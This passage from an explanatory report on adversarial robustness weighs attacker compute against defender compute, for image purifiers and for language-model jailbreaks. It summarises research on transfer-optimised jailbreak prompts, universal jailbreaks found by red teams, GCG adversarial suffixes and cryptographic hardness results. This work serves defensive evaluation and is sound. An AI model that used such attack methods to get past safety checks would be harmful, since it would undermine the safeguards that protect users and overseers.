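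An attacker can also do most of the computation on a different model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimized prompts on an open model and then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a model with secret weights. Their paper is inconsistent about which open model they used. The success rate rose quickly and then leveled off at 15%. A query limit on the target doesn't restrict this preparation, though the plateau suggests that more preparation wouldn't have helped much, at least with this attack and within ten steps.

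Account bans make each query risky as well as slow, but their effectiveness depends less on how many queries trigger a ban than on how hard it is to open a new account. If a provider bans an account after 20 suspicious queries and an attack needs 5,000, the attacker needs 250 accounts. Opening that many is a nuisance if each takes only an email address, but a serious obstacle if each takes a verified payment card.

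Bans also work only if the provider notices the attack. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording break-ins could replace preventing them, because a clever attacker might erase the record. This is less likely with a hosted model, whose users normally can't alter the provider's logs. Smith reports that logging has since become part of every secure system.

An evaluator can check an enforced budget by trying to exceed it, for instance by opening more accounts, but has no similar way to check how many graphics cards an attacker owns. That seems to me a good reason to include enforced limits in the threat model as facts about the system. They are compatible even with the "infinitely thorough" adversary of the evaluation guidelines, who can have unlimited time and hardware and still get only 100 queries.

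### Frameworks that state the attacker's resources

*Schneider on Security* tells designers to decide on the threats before building a defense, because they may otherwise protect against the wrong adversary. It adds that better-resourced attackers are generally more dangerous, but that motivation can make up for a lack of funding. An estimate based only on an attack's cost could therefore miss a determined amateur.

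RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers the theft of model weights and classifies attackers by what it calls operational capacity, from opportunistic criminals to highly resourced nation-state operations. The top class is roughly equivalent to 1,000 experts spending years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking. It also estimates how feasible each one is for each class of attacker and defines five security levels, according to a summary of the same title by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

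RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same approach to research secrets, with 44 ways of attacking and five security levels matched to five classes of attacker. It describes its framework as conditional, setting out what a company would probably need to protect a particular secret from a particular adversary rather than prescribing one level for everyone. Robustness claims could take the same form. Readers can compare a claim like "about 50% accurate against attackers who spend four minutes per image" with the attackers they face, and reject it if it doesn't fit.

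For language models, the best-known figures on attackers' effort come from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body whose red team tests safeguards by trying to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart; the later one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for certain kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the red team, gives an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, which is about the same ratio. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that his team had needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

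Every system the institute has tested remained vulnerable, so worst-case robustness has not improved. Measured by the effort an attack takes, robustness has improved a lot, but only for some requests. Davies says it took about five hours to get answers about biological misuse from one model and about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. His team also found models with openly available weights about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, as one would expect if the owner of a closed model can enforce limits that the publisher of an open one can't.

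These hours measure how long it took to find an attack, not how long it takes to use it. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* explains that the team was looking for a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules. Once somebody publishes one, other people can use it within minutes, until the developer blocks it. The expert time needed to find one isn't fixed either. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

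A developer could still use such figures in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer would estimate how many people want a harmful answer, how many of them would keep trying for seven hours, and how much damage those people could do. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model and 990 give up within an hour. The safeguards would have prevented about 99% of the harm if all 1,000 wanted to write scam emails, but almost none of it if they wanted a biological weapon and only the ten who kept going had the skill to build one.

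## Does the attacker pay more than the defender?

An exact-gradient attack on DiffPure takes about 8,000 times as much computation as purifying the image once. But the defender has to purify every image that arrives, while an attacker may need only one success. Which side uses more computation overall depends on how many of the images are attacks, how many times the defender purifies each one, and whether attackers can reuse earlier work.

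### What the defender pays

Nie and colleagues list running time as one of DiffPure's two major limitations. It grows in proportion to the noise setting t\*, and they say it rules out real-time tasks. The timings from Du and colleagues allow a rough estimate of running time. If 8,000 runs take 18 minutes, one run takes about 0.14 seconds of a graphics card's time. A single image processed alone might take longer, because its 100 cleaning steps have to run one after another and may leave much of the card idle.

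Suppose a website purifies a million images a day on cards that rent for 50 cents an hour, the price assumed earlier for the spammer. Purifying them takes about 37 hours of card time and costs about $19, while one exact-gradient attack costs 15 cents. If one of the million images is an attack, the website spends 125 times as much as the attacker. The two would spend the same if one image in 8,000 were an attack.

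Spending more than the attackers can be worthwhile. The website's owner should compare the $19 with the harm the purifier prevents, just as each attacker compares 15 cents with the value of a success. So the owner also needs to know how much robustness the purifier adds.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, retested nine defenses that do extra work on each input. Some purify the image, and others adjust the classifier's weights or internal activations while it runs. Each row below is one defense, tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, except that the 59× row uses 2/255:

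| Running time, compared with the plain classifier | Robust accuracy claimed | Robust accuracy retested | Plain classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| 4× | 65.1% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| 40× | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| 46× | 65.7% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| 59× | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| 176× | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| 407× | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
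| 518× | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Four of the nine defenses made the classifier less robust, and one made no difference. The slowest defense added less than four points. Only the 176× defense, a purifier built on a generative model related to DiffPure's, added a lot, and its 33.7% is far below what several plain classifiers achieve with no extra computation per image. The multiples are approximate because running times depend on the hardware and software, but robustness does not appear to rise with the defender's computation.

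### The bill for attacking one image

The energy-based purifier, which took Du and colleagues about 13 minutes per image to attack, allows a similar calculation for the attacker. They used four workstations with three graphics cards each, but don't say how many cards worked on one experiment. At an assumed 50 cents per card per hour, the possible bills are:

| Cards working at once | One image | 510 images |
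|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 cents | $55 |
| 3 | 33 cents | $166 |
| 12 | $1.30 | $663 |

Rental prices vary with the card and change often, but at a higher price of $5 an hour, attacking one image would still cost only about $1 to $13. An attacker with a specific target could easily pay that, and even the largest bill for 510 images is small for a research group.

The ratio also assumes that the defender purifies each image once. But an operator may average the classifier's output over many runs to get a steadier label. With 50 runs per image, the defender pays 50 times as much. The attacker pays no more than before, because averaging gradients over 20 runs at each PGD step still gives a good enough direction. The ratio falls accordingly:

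8,000 ÷ 50 = 160

The attacker and defender now use the same amount of compute when one image in 160 is an attack. If the attacker uses the surrogate process, which takes 4 minutes instead of 18, this becomes about one in 36. Hill and colleagues averaged 150 runs to get the published result for their energy-based purifier, which would change the exact-gradient figure to about one in 53.

In Du and colleagues' tests, averaging 50 runs raised DiffPure's accuracy on unattacked images from 89.00% to 93.33%, while its accuracy under the exact-gradient attack fell slightly. The extra computation may be worthwhile for the gain in ordinary accuracy, but it lowers the ratio of the attacker's compute to the defender's without making the system harder to fool.

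Measured times suggest an even smaller ratio. Du and colleagues needed 27 seconds per image to retest finished attacks on the energy-based purifier, and their usual retest averages 50 runs. Thirteen minutes is about 29 times as long. The two jobs may have used different numbers of cards, or the 27 seconds may cover several saved versions of each image, so 29 isn't a reliable replacement for 160. Still, the gap is a reason to measure the ratio on real hardware before relying on a count of runs.

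### Reusing an attack

Both calculations assume that the attacker starts from scratch and runs the attack through the whole defense for every image. In a transfer attack, the attacker avoids this by crafting the image on a model that needs less compute and then submitting it to the defended model.

SODEF, the defense in the 2× row of the table, adds a layer to the classifier that solves a differential equation and is meant to keep the answer the same when the input changes slightly. Its developers tested a transfer attack by running AutoAttack on the plain classifier and passing the resulting images to SODEF. When Croce and colleagues repeated this on 1,000 images, SODEF kept 60.9% robust accuracy. They point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails, so most of the transferred images contained no attack. AutoAttack also stops once the classifier picks a wrong label,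 without further increasing the classifier's confidence in that label.

Croce and colleagues instead ran 100 iterations of APGD on every image, using several losses, and continued even after the plain classifier had misclassified the image. This attack reduced SODEF's robust accuracy to 52.2%, slightly below the plain classifier's 53.9%, without computing any gradients through SODEF.

A transfer attack can make the defender's running time irrelevant to the attacker. Croce and colleagues' attack used five versions of the loss and took about 1,500 runs of the plain classifier, counting each gradient as three runs. The slowest defense in the table takes as long per image as 518 runs of its classifier. If the same kind of attack transferred to it, attacking an image would take less time than running the defense three times.

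DiffPure resists the simplest version of this attack. Nie and colleagues report that AutoAttack reduced the undefended classifier's robust accuracy to zero, but that attacks that ignored the purifier hurt DiffPure much less than adaptive attacks did. This is good evidence that an attacker has to take the purifier into account. A stronger transfer test is possible, though, because AutoAttack stops at the first wrong label, which would weaken these images too. An attacker could keep changing each image until the classifier was more confident in the wrong label, and more of the attack's effect might then survive the noise.

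The success of the surrogate process shows that a copy of DiffPure that takes less compute can stand in for much of the original. The one-step DDIM version takes even less, and Li and colleagues found it about as robust as the 100-step one. An attacker might craft images on it with about a hundredth of the purification compute. However, equal robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that the same images fool both versions, and this transfer seems to be untested.

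An attacker can also reduce the computation per image by finding one perturbation that works on many images. In 2017 Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that such universal perturbations exist for ordinary classifiers. Adding a single pattern, too faint to notice easily, changed the labels the classifiers gave to most ImageNet photographs. Suppose that finding a universal perturbation for DiffPure took as much computation as attacking 1,000 images separately, or about 300 hours on one card. If the attacker then used it on 100,000 images, the computation would average the equivalent of 80 purifier runs per image, instead of 8,000.

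It is unclear whether DiffPure has a useful universal perturbation. Du and colleagues optimized each image separately, so their results don't show whether one exists. It would have to survive every draw of noise on pictures the attacker hadn't seen, which is harder than surviving the noise on one known picture. Still, a defender can't treat 8,000 runs as the minimum needed per image without testing for a universal perturbation.

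### When both sides buy more computation

Adding cleaning steps lengthens the attack and the defense equally and seems to provide little extra robustness. Nie and colleagues tried steps a tenth as long, which required about ten times as many network calls, and robust accuracy barely changed. They kept the longer steps to save time.

Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, found in large-scale experiments that attackers can often generate adversarial examples in linear time, which he says gives them a computational advantage over defenders. Linear time means that the attack's running time grows in proportion to the size of the problem, but this doesn't show which side uses more compute at a given size. For example, an attack on DiffPure also takes time proportional to the number of cleaning steps, yet it needs 8,000 runs. But if the attacker's compute grows only in proportion to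 the defender's, the defender can't increase its relative advantage by using more.

Adversarial training differs in that the developer uses the compute once, and each later input takes no extra compute to process. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the compute used for this training with the compute used by the attacker. They turned language models into classifiers for tasks such as recognizing spam. They tested Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a family of research models ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters.

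Their main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text and uses gradients to replace them with tokens that make the wrong label more likely. In each round of the defense, they attacked the current model to get 200 new adversarial examples, added these to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from ordinary data. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds.

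Howe and colleagues then compared the training compute with the compute the attacker needed to succeed on 2% of the spam examples. Their trend lines have roughly this form:

attack compute needed = constant × (adversarial-training compute)ˢ

Howe and colleagues found that s was below 1 at every model size they tested, so doubling the training compute forced the attacker to use more compute, but less than twice as much. If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would increase the attacker's compute by 41%, and the developer would have to quadruple the training compute to double the attacker's. They conclude that the attacker has the advantage at a fixed model size.

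For a given amount of adversarial-training compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, sufficiently large models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes they tested. The comparison also leaves out the compute the defender uses to pretrain the model and run it on every input, which is greater for larger models.

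The value of s describes how fast the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not which is larger. Another result from Howe and colleagues lets us compare the amounts directly. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining compute on each spam example succeeded half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. Attacking ten examples therefore takes as much compute as all the adversarial training. The figures are approximate, partly because Howe and colleagues had to correct a bug in their compute estimates by hand, but they suggest that a developer who faces thousands of attacks could use far less compute in total than the attackers do, even with s below 1.

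Attackers could narrow that gap by finding a single string that works on many texts. Howe and colleagues instead optimized the added tokens separately for each example, which makes the attack strong but uses a lot of compute. They didn't measure how much compute a shared string would save.

An attacker may also do better with an attack that the developer didn't train against. When Howe and colleagues attacked the spam classifiers with added tokens placed 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, the larger models kept most of their robustness. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack. That placement takes much more computation, because the software can no longer reuse its calculations for the text that follows. This test also used only one random seed. All of these results concern classifiers and one kind of defense. Howe and colleagues also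 tested Qwen2.5 models that write free text and found the larger ones more robust, but didn't make an equivalent comparison of attack and defense for them.

### Buying robustness with longer answers

Reasoning models give the defender another way to use computation, because they generate intermediate text before answering and a developer can let them generate more. Zaremba and colleagues proposed in 2025 that longer reasoning could defend against attacks. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the model was told to ignore any text between two tags, and the attacker filled that space with tokens chosen to force a particular output. More reasoning pushed the success rates of several attacks toward zero.

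Extra reasoning helped much less with altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a reasoning model called o1-v on Attack-Bard, a set of 200 images that other researchers had altered to fool several vision models. The images weren't designed for o1-v, but they fooled it 46% of the time, and still 39% of the time with the most reasoning tested.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that extra computation helps only if the model can still make sense of the attacked input, which depends on its having trained on something similar. They tested this on three versions of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. One had no adversarial training, another had a lightly retrained image encoder, and the last had adversarial training throughout. For each picture, a PGD attack tried to force a wrong answer about an object's shape, color or texture. The defense was a passage in the prompt telling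 the model to trust a written description over the image if they conflicted, and McDonald and colleagues spent more computation by repeating the description. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, with a perturbation budget of 64/255:

| Adversarial training | No description | Description once | Description five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
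| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

For the extensively trained model, adding a few words of description to the prompt doubled the number of steps the attacker needed. The defender's computation rose very little, so the ratio of the attacker's computation to the defender's increased. Most of the gain came from including the description at all. Repeating it may have helped further, but the averages (50.8 and 63.2) come from only 12 combinations of picture and question, and the difference between them is within the likely error.

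This defense would be hard to use in practice. In McDonald and colleagues' printed example, the question is about the shape of a soccer ball, and the description says the ball is round. An operator who could supply that description wouldn't need the model's answer. The perturbation budget is also eight times the usual 8/255, and successful attacks on the extensively trained model visibly gave the ball a boxy shape, so "cube" was no longer clearly a mistake. The attack is also still short, at 63 steps.

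In a second experiment, closer to ordinary use, McDonald and colleagues asked the same models to classify the Attack-Bard images with either at most 5 tokens of output or up to 500 tokens of reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy on attacked images rose from 62% to 73% for the extensively trained model and from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one. The model without adversarial training improved from 38% to 44.5%, a gain that was not significant at the 1% level they used.

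The two adversarially trained models improved by almost exactly as much on the unaltered versions of the pictures, by 10.5 and 9.5 points. Reasoning seems to have made them better at classifying images in general, and adversarial training let them keep that benefit under attack. The defender would have to generate up to 100 times as many output tokens for every image. The attackers needed no extra computation because they had made the pictures years earlier for other models. An attack designed for these models and their reasoning might do more damage.

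Size alone didn't produce the same benefit. Reasoning gave no significant improvement on attacked images for the 90-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-Vision or the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. InternVL 3.5, a smaller model with 20 billion parameters that was trained to reason at length, gained substantially from thousands of tokens of reasoning, but only after McDonald and colleagues had given its image encoder light adversarial training. A developer who wants to improve robustness with longer answers should probably do that training first, since it uses compute once, while longer answers use more compute for every input.

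## When does computational hardness give real security?

Anyone with unlimited computing power could read almost all the world's encrypted messages. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* that no method using a short key to encrypt a much longer message is secure against such an attacker. Banks rely on such methods anyway, and few people would call the methods insecure. Someone arguing for DiffPure can fairly ask why the computation an attack requires counts as security for a cipher but not for DiffPure.

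### What makes a cipher's attack cost count

People can rely on the cost of attacking a good cipher because the cipher has four properties:

- The attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key, while the user's work grows slowly.
- There is good evidence against a shortcut, ideally a proof that breaking the cipher would also solve a well-studied problem.
- The best known attack needs vastly more computation than any attacker has.
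- The security depends on a secret that the user can replace.

DiffPure has none of these properties. The first is exponential growth, as in encryption, where each extra bit of key doubles the number of possible keys. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) encrypts data in 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 rounds with a 256-bit key, so the longer key requires about 40% more computation from the user but multiplies the number of possible keys by 2¹²⁸.

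DiffPure's operator can add cleaning steps, but that lengthens the attack and the defense in the same proportion, so the attacker still needs about 8,000 times as much compute as the operator. Noisier gradients would force the attacker to average over more runs, but the number of runs grows with the square of the noise rather than exponentially. Because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a gradient ten times as noisy needs about a hundred times as many runs.

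Slowing attacker and defender by the same factor can be useful in security. Websites, for example, protect stored passwords with deliberately slow functions. Suppose there are a trillion possible passwords and each guess takes 0.1 seconds to check. A user who logs in hardly notices the delay, but a thief with the password file needs about 3,200 years on one machine to try every password. At a million guesses a second, the same search would take 12 days. The delay is valuable because it applies to each of a trillion guesses, whereas in an attack on DiffPure the slowdown applies to about 2,000 gradient computations.

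The evidence against shortcuts is also much weaker for DiffPure. The best evidence is a reduction, a proof that anyone who could break the system could also solve another problem, such as factoring large numbers, with little extra work. AES has no such proof, only a long record of failed attacks. DiffPure's two theorems describe what noise does to images and do not involve an attacker's computation. Attackers have quickly found shortcuts, such as the surrogate process.

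An attack on DiffPure takes about 8,000 (2¹³) runs of the defense, while a search for a 128-bit key takes up to 2¹²⁸ trials. These margins are hard to compare directly because one run of DiffPure is much more work than one trial, but both can be converted roughly into elementary operations. If a graphics card performs 10 trillion operations a second, the 18-minute attack on DiffPure takes about 2⁵³ operations. If testing one key takes about 500 operations, the whole key search takes about 2¹³⁷.

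The conversion narrows the gap from 2¹¹⁵ to 2⁸⁴. At the rental price that makes an attack on DiffPure cost 15 cents, the key search would still cost about 3 × 10²⁴ dollars, more than 20 billion times the world's yearly economic output. If computation per dollar kept doubling every two and a half years, that cost would take about 210 years to fall to 15 cents. By contrast, if a purifier were a million times as expensive to attack as DiffPure, the attack would cost only $150,000.

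A cipher's user also has a secret key, which lets them decrypt quickly while everyone else has to search. If the key leaks, the user can pick a new one, and the attacker has to start again. DiffPure has no equivalent of a key. An operator who keeps the weights secret could retrain the networks after a leak, but that takes far more computation than choosing 128 random bits, and images crafted against the old networks might still fool the new ones.

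### Borrowing security from a digital signature

A classifier can have all four properties, as Garg and colleagues showed by building one. They first defined robustness as a game, which is how cryptographers usually define security:

1. A challenger draws training examples and trains a classifier.
2. The challenger draws a new test example and gives the attacker both the image and its correct label.
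3. The attacker, who can query the classifier and draw more examples, returns an altered image.
4. The attacker wins if the altered image differs from the original in at most b bits and the classifier gives it a wrong label without rejecting it as tampered.

An attacker who returns the image unaltered wins if the classifier gets it wrong, so ordinary mistakes still count against the defense. The classifier is computationally robust with risk R if no efficient attacker wins with a probability noticeably above R. An attacker is efficient if its computation grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³, which excludes searches that grow like 2ⁿ. The attacker in this game therefore has a perturbation budget and a compute budget, as in the two-budget definition of robust accuracy, but the compute budget is a limit on the rate of growth instead of a number of minutes.

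Their construction uses a digital signature, a short code that someone computes from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but without the secret key nobody can feasibly sign a new message. Garg and colleagues start with any classification problem and any classifier for it, however easy to fool, and build a new problem from them. Each example in the new problem comes about as follows:

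1. Draw an image and its label from the original problem.
2. Generate a new pair of keys, one secret and one public.
3. Sign the image with the secret key, which does not become part of the example.
4. Write the public key in an error-correcting code, with enough redundancy that a reader can recover it after someone changes a fixed fraction of its bits.
5. Join the image, the signature and the encoded public key into one input, with the original label.

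The new classifier recovers the public key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid, it returns the old classifier's label for the image. Otherwise it rejects the input.

None of the attacker's options works. Changing only the signature leaves the image and its label as they were. Changing the image requires a new signature, which the attacker can't compute. The attacker could sign a changed image after replacing the public key with one whose secret key they know, but that requires changing more bits of the encoded key than the limit allows. For example, if the encoded key has 10,000 bits and the code tolerates changes to 10% of them, an attacker who may change any 1,000 bits of the input still can't substitute a key.

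An attacker with unlimited computation can find a valid signature for an altered image by trying every possibility. Signatures are short, so the forgery adds only a few changed bits. If the old classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary images but can be fooled on 90% of them, efficient attackers succeed against the new classifier about 5% of the time, while unlimited attackers succeed at least 90% of the time. Adversarial examples still exist for most images, but finding them takes an infeasible amount of computation.

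The proof is a reduction showing that any efficient attacker who beats the classifier could be used to forge signatures. Every image has its own keys, and longer keys make forgery exponentially harder if the underlying assumption holds. The classifier contains no secret, so publishing it would not help an attacker. DiffPure's long computation offers none of these guarantees.

But the task is artificial, because somebody has to sign every image before an attacker can touch it, and most photographs arrive with no signature. A camera could sign its own pictures, which would reveal later changes to the file, but it would also sign a picture of a road sign with an adversarial sticker on it. Ordinary resizing or compression would invalidate the signature, so the classifier would reject harmless pictures. The construction protects the file, but the original classifier is as easy to fool as before.

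A system can't always reject an input. A self-driving car, for example, has to act when it sees a sign. Garg and colleagues therefore give a second construction that always returns one of two labels and repeats the signature many times so that an attacker can't change every copy. Efficient attackers almost never succeed against it, while attackers with unlimited computation can reduce its accuracy to chance. This construction works only for a specially designed problem and can't be applied to an existing one.

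Garg and colleagues anticipate the complaint that their example is ad hoc, and reply that nobody had previously proved that computational hardness could help robustness. They also note that the number of ways to alter a large input is exponential, so a big gap between limited and unlimited attackers might exist for natural tasks too. This second reply gives little reassurance about image classifiers, because PGD follows the gradient instead of searching through all the alterations, and on most networks that works. Saeed Mahloujifar and Mohammad Mahmoody had also proved in 2019 that an efficient attack exists when the parts of the input are statistically independent and the limit is on how many parts change, so hardness can't help in that case.

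Garg and colleagues also prove that if a classifier resists efficient attackers noticeably better than unlimited ones, and someone can efficiently generate examples of the task, then it is possible to generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. A purifier that is computationally robust in this sense would therefore have to contain a source of such puzzles. The signature is that source in the construction above, but nobody has identified one in DiffPure.

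### Worst-case and typical hardness

Finding an adversarial example is formally hard even for an ordinary network. Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that it is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type whose basic operation replaces negative numbers with zero. Solutions to NP-complete problems are quick to check, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The proof shows that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. An attack that always worked efficiently could therefore also solve satisfiability, the NP-complete problem of finding inputs that make a logical formula true.

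Training a robust network is harder still, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is right. The difference is in the logic of the two tasks, where f is the classifier, θ its weights, and x′ any image within ε of x:

attack: there is an x′ with f(x′) ≠ f(x)

robust training: there is a θ such that, for every x′, f(x′) = f(x)

An attacker who guesses a good x′ can confirm it by running the network once, but a developer who guesses good weights still has to rule out every possible x′, which is as hard as running a perfect attack and seeing it fail. Marro and Lombardi suggest this is one reason attackers keep breaking new defenses.

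They also describe Counter-Attack, a defense that reverses the order. It attacks each incoming image and flags it if it finds another image within ε that gets a different label. If an attacker changes x into an image x′ within ε that gets a different label, a perfect check will always flag x′, because x is within ε of it. To evade the check, the attacker must move farther than ε from x and find a mislabeled image with no differently labeled image within ε. That search has the same two-level form as robust training, so in the worst case, fooling Counter-Attack is harder than running it.

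Counter-Attack wouldn't be a practical substitute for purification. Its operator has to solve an NP-hard problem for every image, whereas a cipher's user does very little work. It would also flag nearly every image, including unaltered ones, if the classifier were weak, because PGD at 8/255 fools an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier on practically every image. Marro and Lombardi present it as a proof of concept, to be combined with a classifier that is already fairly robust.

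The proven hardness also gives little protection in practice, because it concerns the worst case. If the usual conjectures hold, NP-completeness rules out an efficient method that succeeds on every network and every image. But the networks in the proof are built to encode difficult formulas, and networks trained on photographs may be much easier to attack. Cryptography needs a stronger kind of hardness, in which almost every key a user might generate is hard to find. In 1978, Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a cipher based on an NP-complete problem, but the keys it produced were easy cases of that problem, and Adi Shamir broke the cipher in 1982.

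Marro and Lombardi's own experiments show that typical cases can be easy. They attacked small networks, with 2,000 to 80,000 parameters, on about 2,300 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, they used an exact solver to find the nearest adversarial example and ran seven ordinary attacks, including PGD, to find one as close as possible. On average, the closest example the attacks found was only about 2% farther away than the solver's on CIFAR-10 and 4% to 5% farther on MNIST. With their faster settings, the seven attacks took about 8 hours on one desktop computer. The full set of experiments, including the exact solver, took 45,000 processor-hours on a computing cluster.

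They had to leave out the images for which the solver couldn't prove that it had found the nearest adversarial example (about 12% on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10), and those may have been the hard cases. The networks were also tiny, and none had a purifier. Still, the attacks didn't need to solve the NP-hard problem perfectly, because an attacker needs only some adversarial example within ε, and the nearest one is usually well within that distance.

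### Hardness that burdens the defender

Some well-known results link adversarial examples to cryptography but don't help defenders, because they concern how hard it is to learn a robust classifier, and the attack itself may be trivial. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) considered four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. They constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle, at least for learning methods that use only statistical averages of the data, as most do. An ordinary classifier for this task is easy to learn and a robust one exists, but such methods would need an exponential number of steps to find it.

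A few months later, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) gave a simpler example in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*. The two classes are truly random bit strings and strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know two large primes. Each string also carries one extra value that reveals its class.

A learner can classify perfectly by reading the extra value, but an attacker can defeat that classifier by changing the value. A robust classifier would have to tell the generator's strings from random ones. Someone who knows the primes can do this easily, but learning to do it from examples would break a standard cryptographic assumption. The computational hardness in this task therefore affects only the learner, since the attack takes almost no computation.

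*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) identifies and removes a limitation in this example. The robust classifier undoes an attack by trying every small set of bits that the attacker might have changed. There are about 166 million ways to change three bits in a 1,000-bit string, but about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to change ten, so the classifier is efficient only if the attacker changes just a few bits. The paper adds an error-correcting code, which lets an efficient classifier tolerate changes to as many as an eighth of the bits, while learning a robust classifier remains infeasible.

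Degwekar and colleagues doubt that this is true of photographs. They prove that any task with an efficient robust classifier that is hard to learn would yield one-way functions, which much of cryptography is built on. They would be very surprised to find such functions in a natural image task, so they suggest that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, there is probably an efficient way to learn it. They admit that their definition of "hard to learn" is strict, which weakens the conclusion. Even if they are wrong, an operator couldn't use this kind of hardness to deter attackers.

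### Does GPU memory work as a barrier?

A limit on an attacker's memory can give provable security without assuming that any problem is hard to compute. In the bounded-storage model, which the cryptographer Ueli Maurer proposed in 1992, a source broadcasts a stream of random bits too long for anyone to store. Two people use a short shared key to choose a few positions in the stream. They record the bits at those positions and combine them to hide a message. An attacker has to decide what to store before learning the positions, so will almost certainly lack some of the bits. No amount of later computation can recover them, even if the key leaks after the broadcast.

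In the bounded-storage model, an attacker can't recompute a missing piece of the random broadcast, and the limit covers all the storage the attacker has. The memory limit on attacking DiffPure is weaker. Checkpointing gets around it by recomputing activations instead of storing them, and data that doesn't fit in GPU memory can go in slower storage.

A purifier would create a real storage barrier only if it used data that the attacker could see only briefly and never reproduce. White-box attackers have the whole defense and generate their own noise, so they can repeat any run exactly. A network too large for an attacker to store would come closer to a real barrier, but the operator would have to store it too.

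*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) does bring techniques from bounded-storage cryptography into this field, but uses them to limit the defender. In a simplified version of its task, an input contains its label encrypted three times with three very long keys, and the attacker may alter one of the three copies. A model with room for all the keys can decrypt every copy and take the majority. A model with room for only one key is safe if its developer knows in advance which copy the attacker can alter. Otherwise, the attacker alters the copy that the model can read. In the full version, a small model is enough if the developer knows what the attacker can change. When the inputs have around 10,000 parts, a model must be thousands of times larger to be robust to every change the attacker might be allowed to make.

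### Time limits on both sides

More recent theory limits the computation available to both the attacker and the defender. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) let the attacker submit any inputs that the defender can't tell from natural ones. The defender may flag suspicious inputs as well as label them. Głuch and colleagues prove that every learnable classification task allows at least one of three things: a defense, a watermark that proves who trained a model, or a "transferable attack" that fools every defender with a given amount of computation.

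They derive a rule of thumb for defenders. If the attacker can perform T operations, about T² operations are enough to build a defense, provided one exists under their assumptions. In encryption, by contrast, the user does far less work than the attacker. The attack on DiffPure takes roughly 2⁵³ operations, so the rule gives 2¹⁰⁶ for the defender, which is infeasible. However, this amount is sufficient rather than necessary and ignores constant factors, so a particular defense might need much less.

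Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) sharpened the result in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, showing that the watermark is unnecessary when one side has roughly the square of the other's computation. For any classification task that can be learned with little enough computation, either an attacker with compute S can fool every defender with much less than √S, or a defender with compute S can withstand every attacker with much less than √S.

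Encryption can also help the attacker. In one of Gluch and colleagues' examples, each natural input contains its label twice, once in plaintext and once encrypted. The attacker encrypts the true label but writes a random one in plaintext. A defender who can't break the encryption can neither recover the true label nor detect the attack.

Their result most relevant to purification is about defenses that do extra computation after seeing an input, and they name adversarial purification as a practical example. They prove, under several cryptographic assumptions, that this kind of defense can be stronger than any fixed model with the same training budget for tasks with many acceptable answers, such as generating text.

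The task in their proof is a long calculation that nobody can speed up much by doing parts of it in parallel. A question shows the state of the calculation after some number of steps, and a correct answer is a later state with a proof that it is genuine. The answer must be ahead of the question by at least the square root of the question's step number, so a question at step 10,000 needs an answer from step 10,100 or later. Half the questions are encrypted, so the defender can't see how far along they are.

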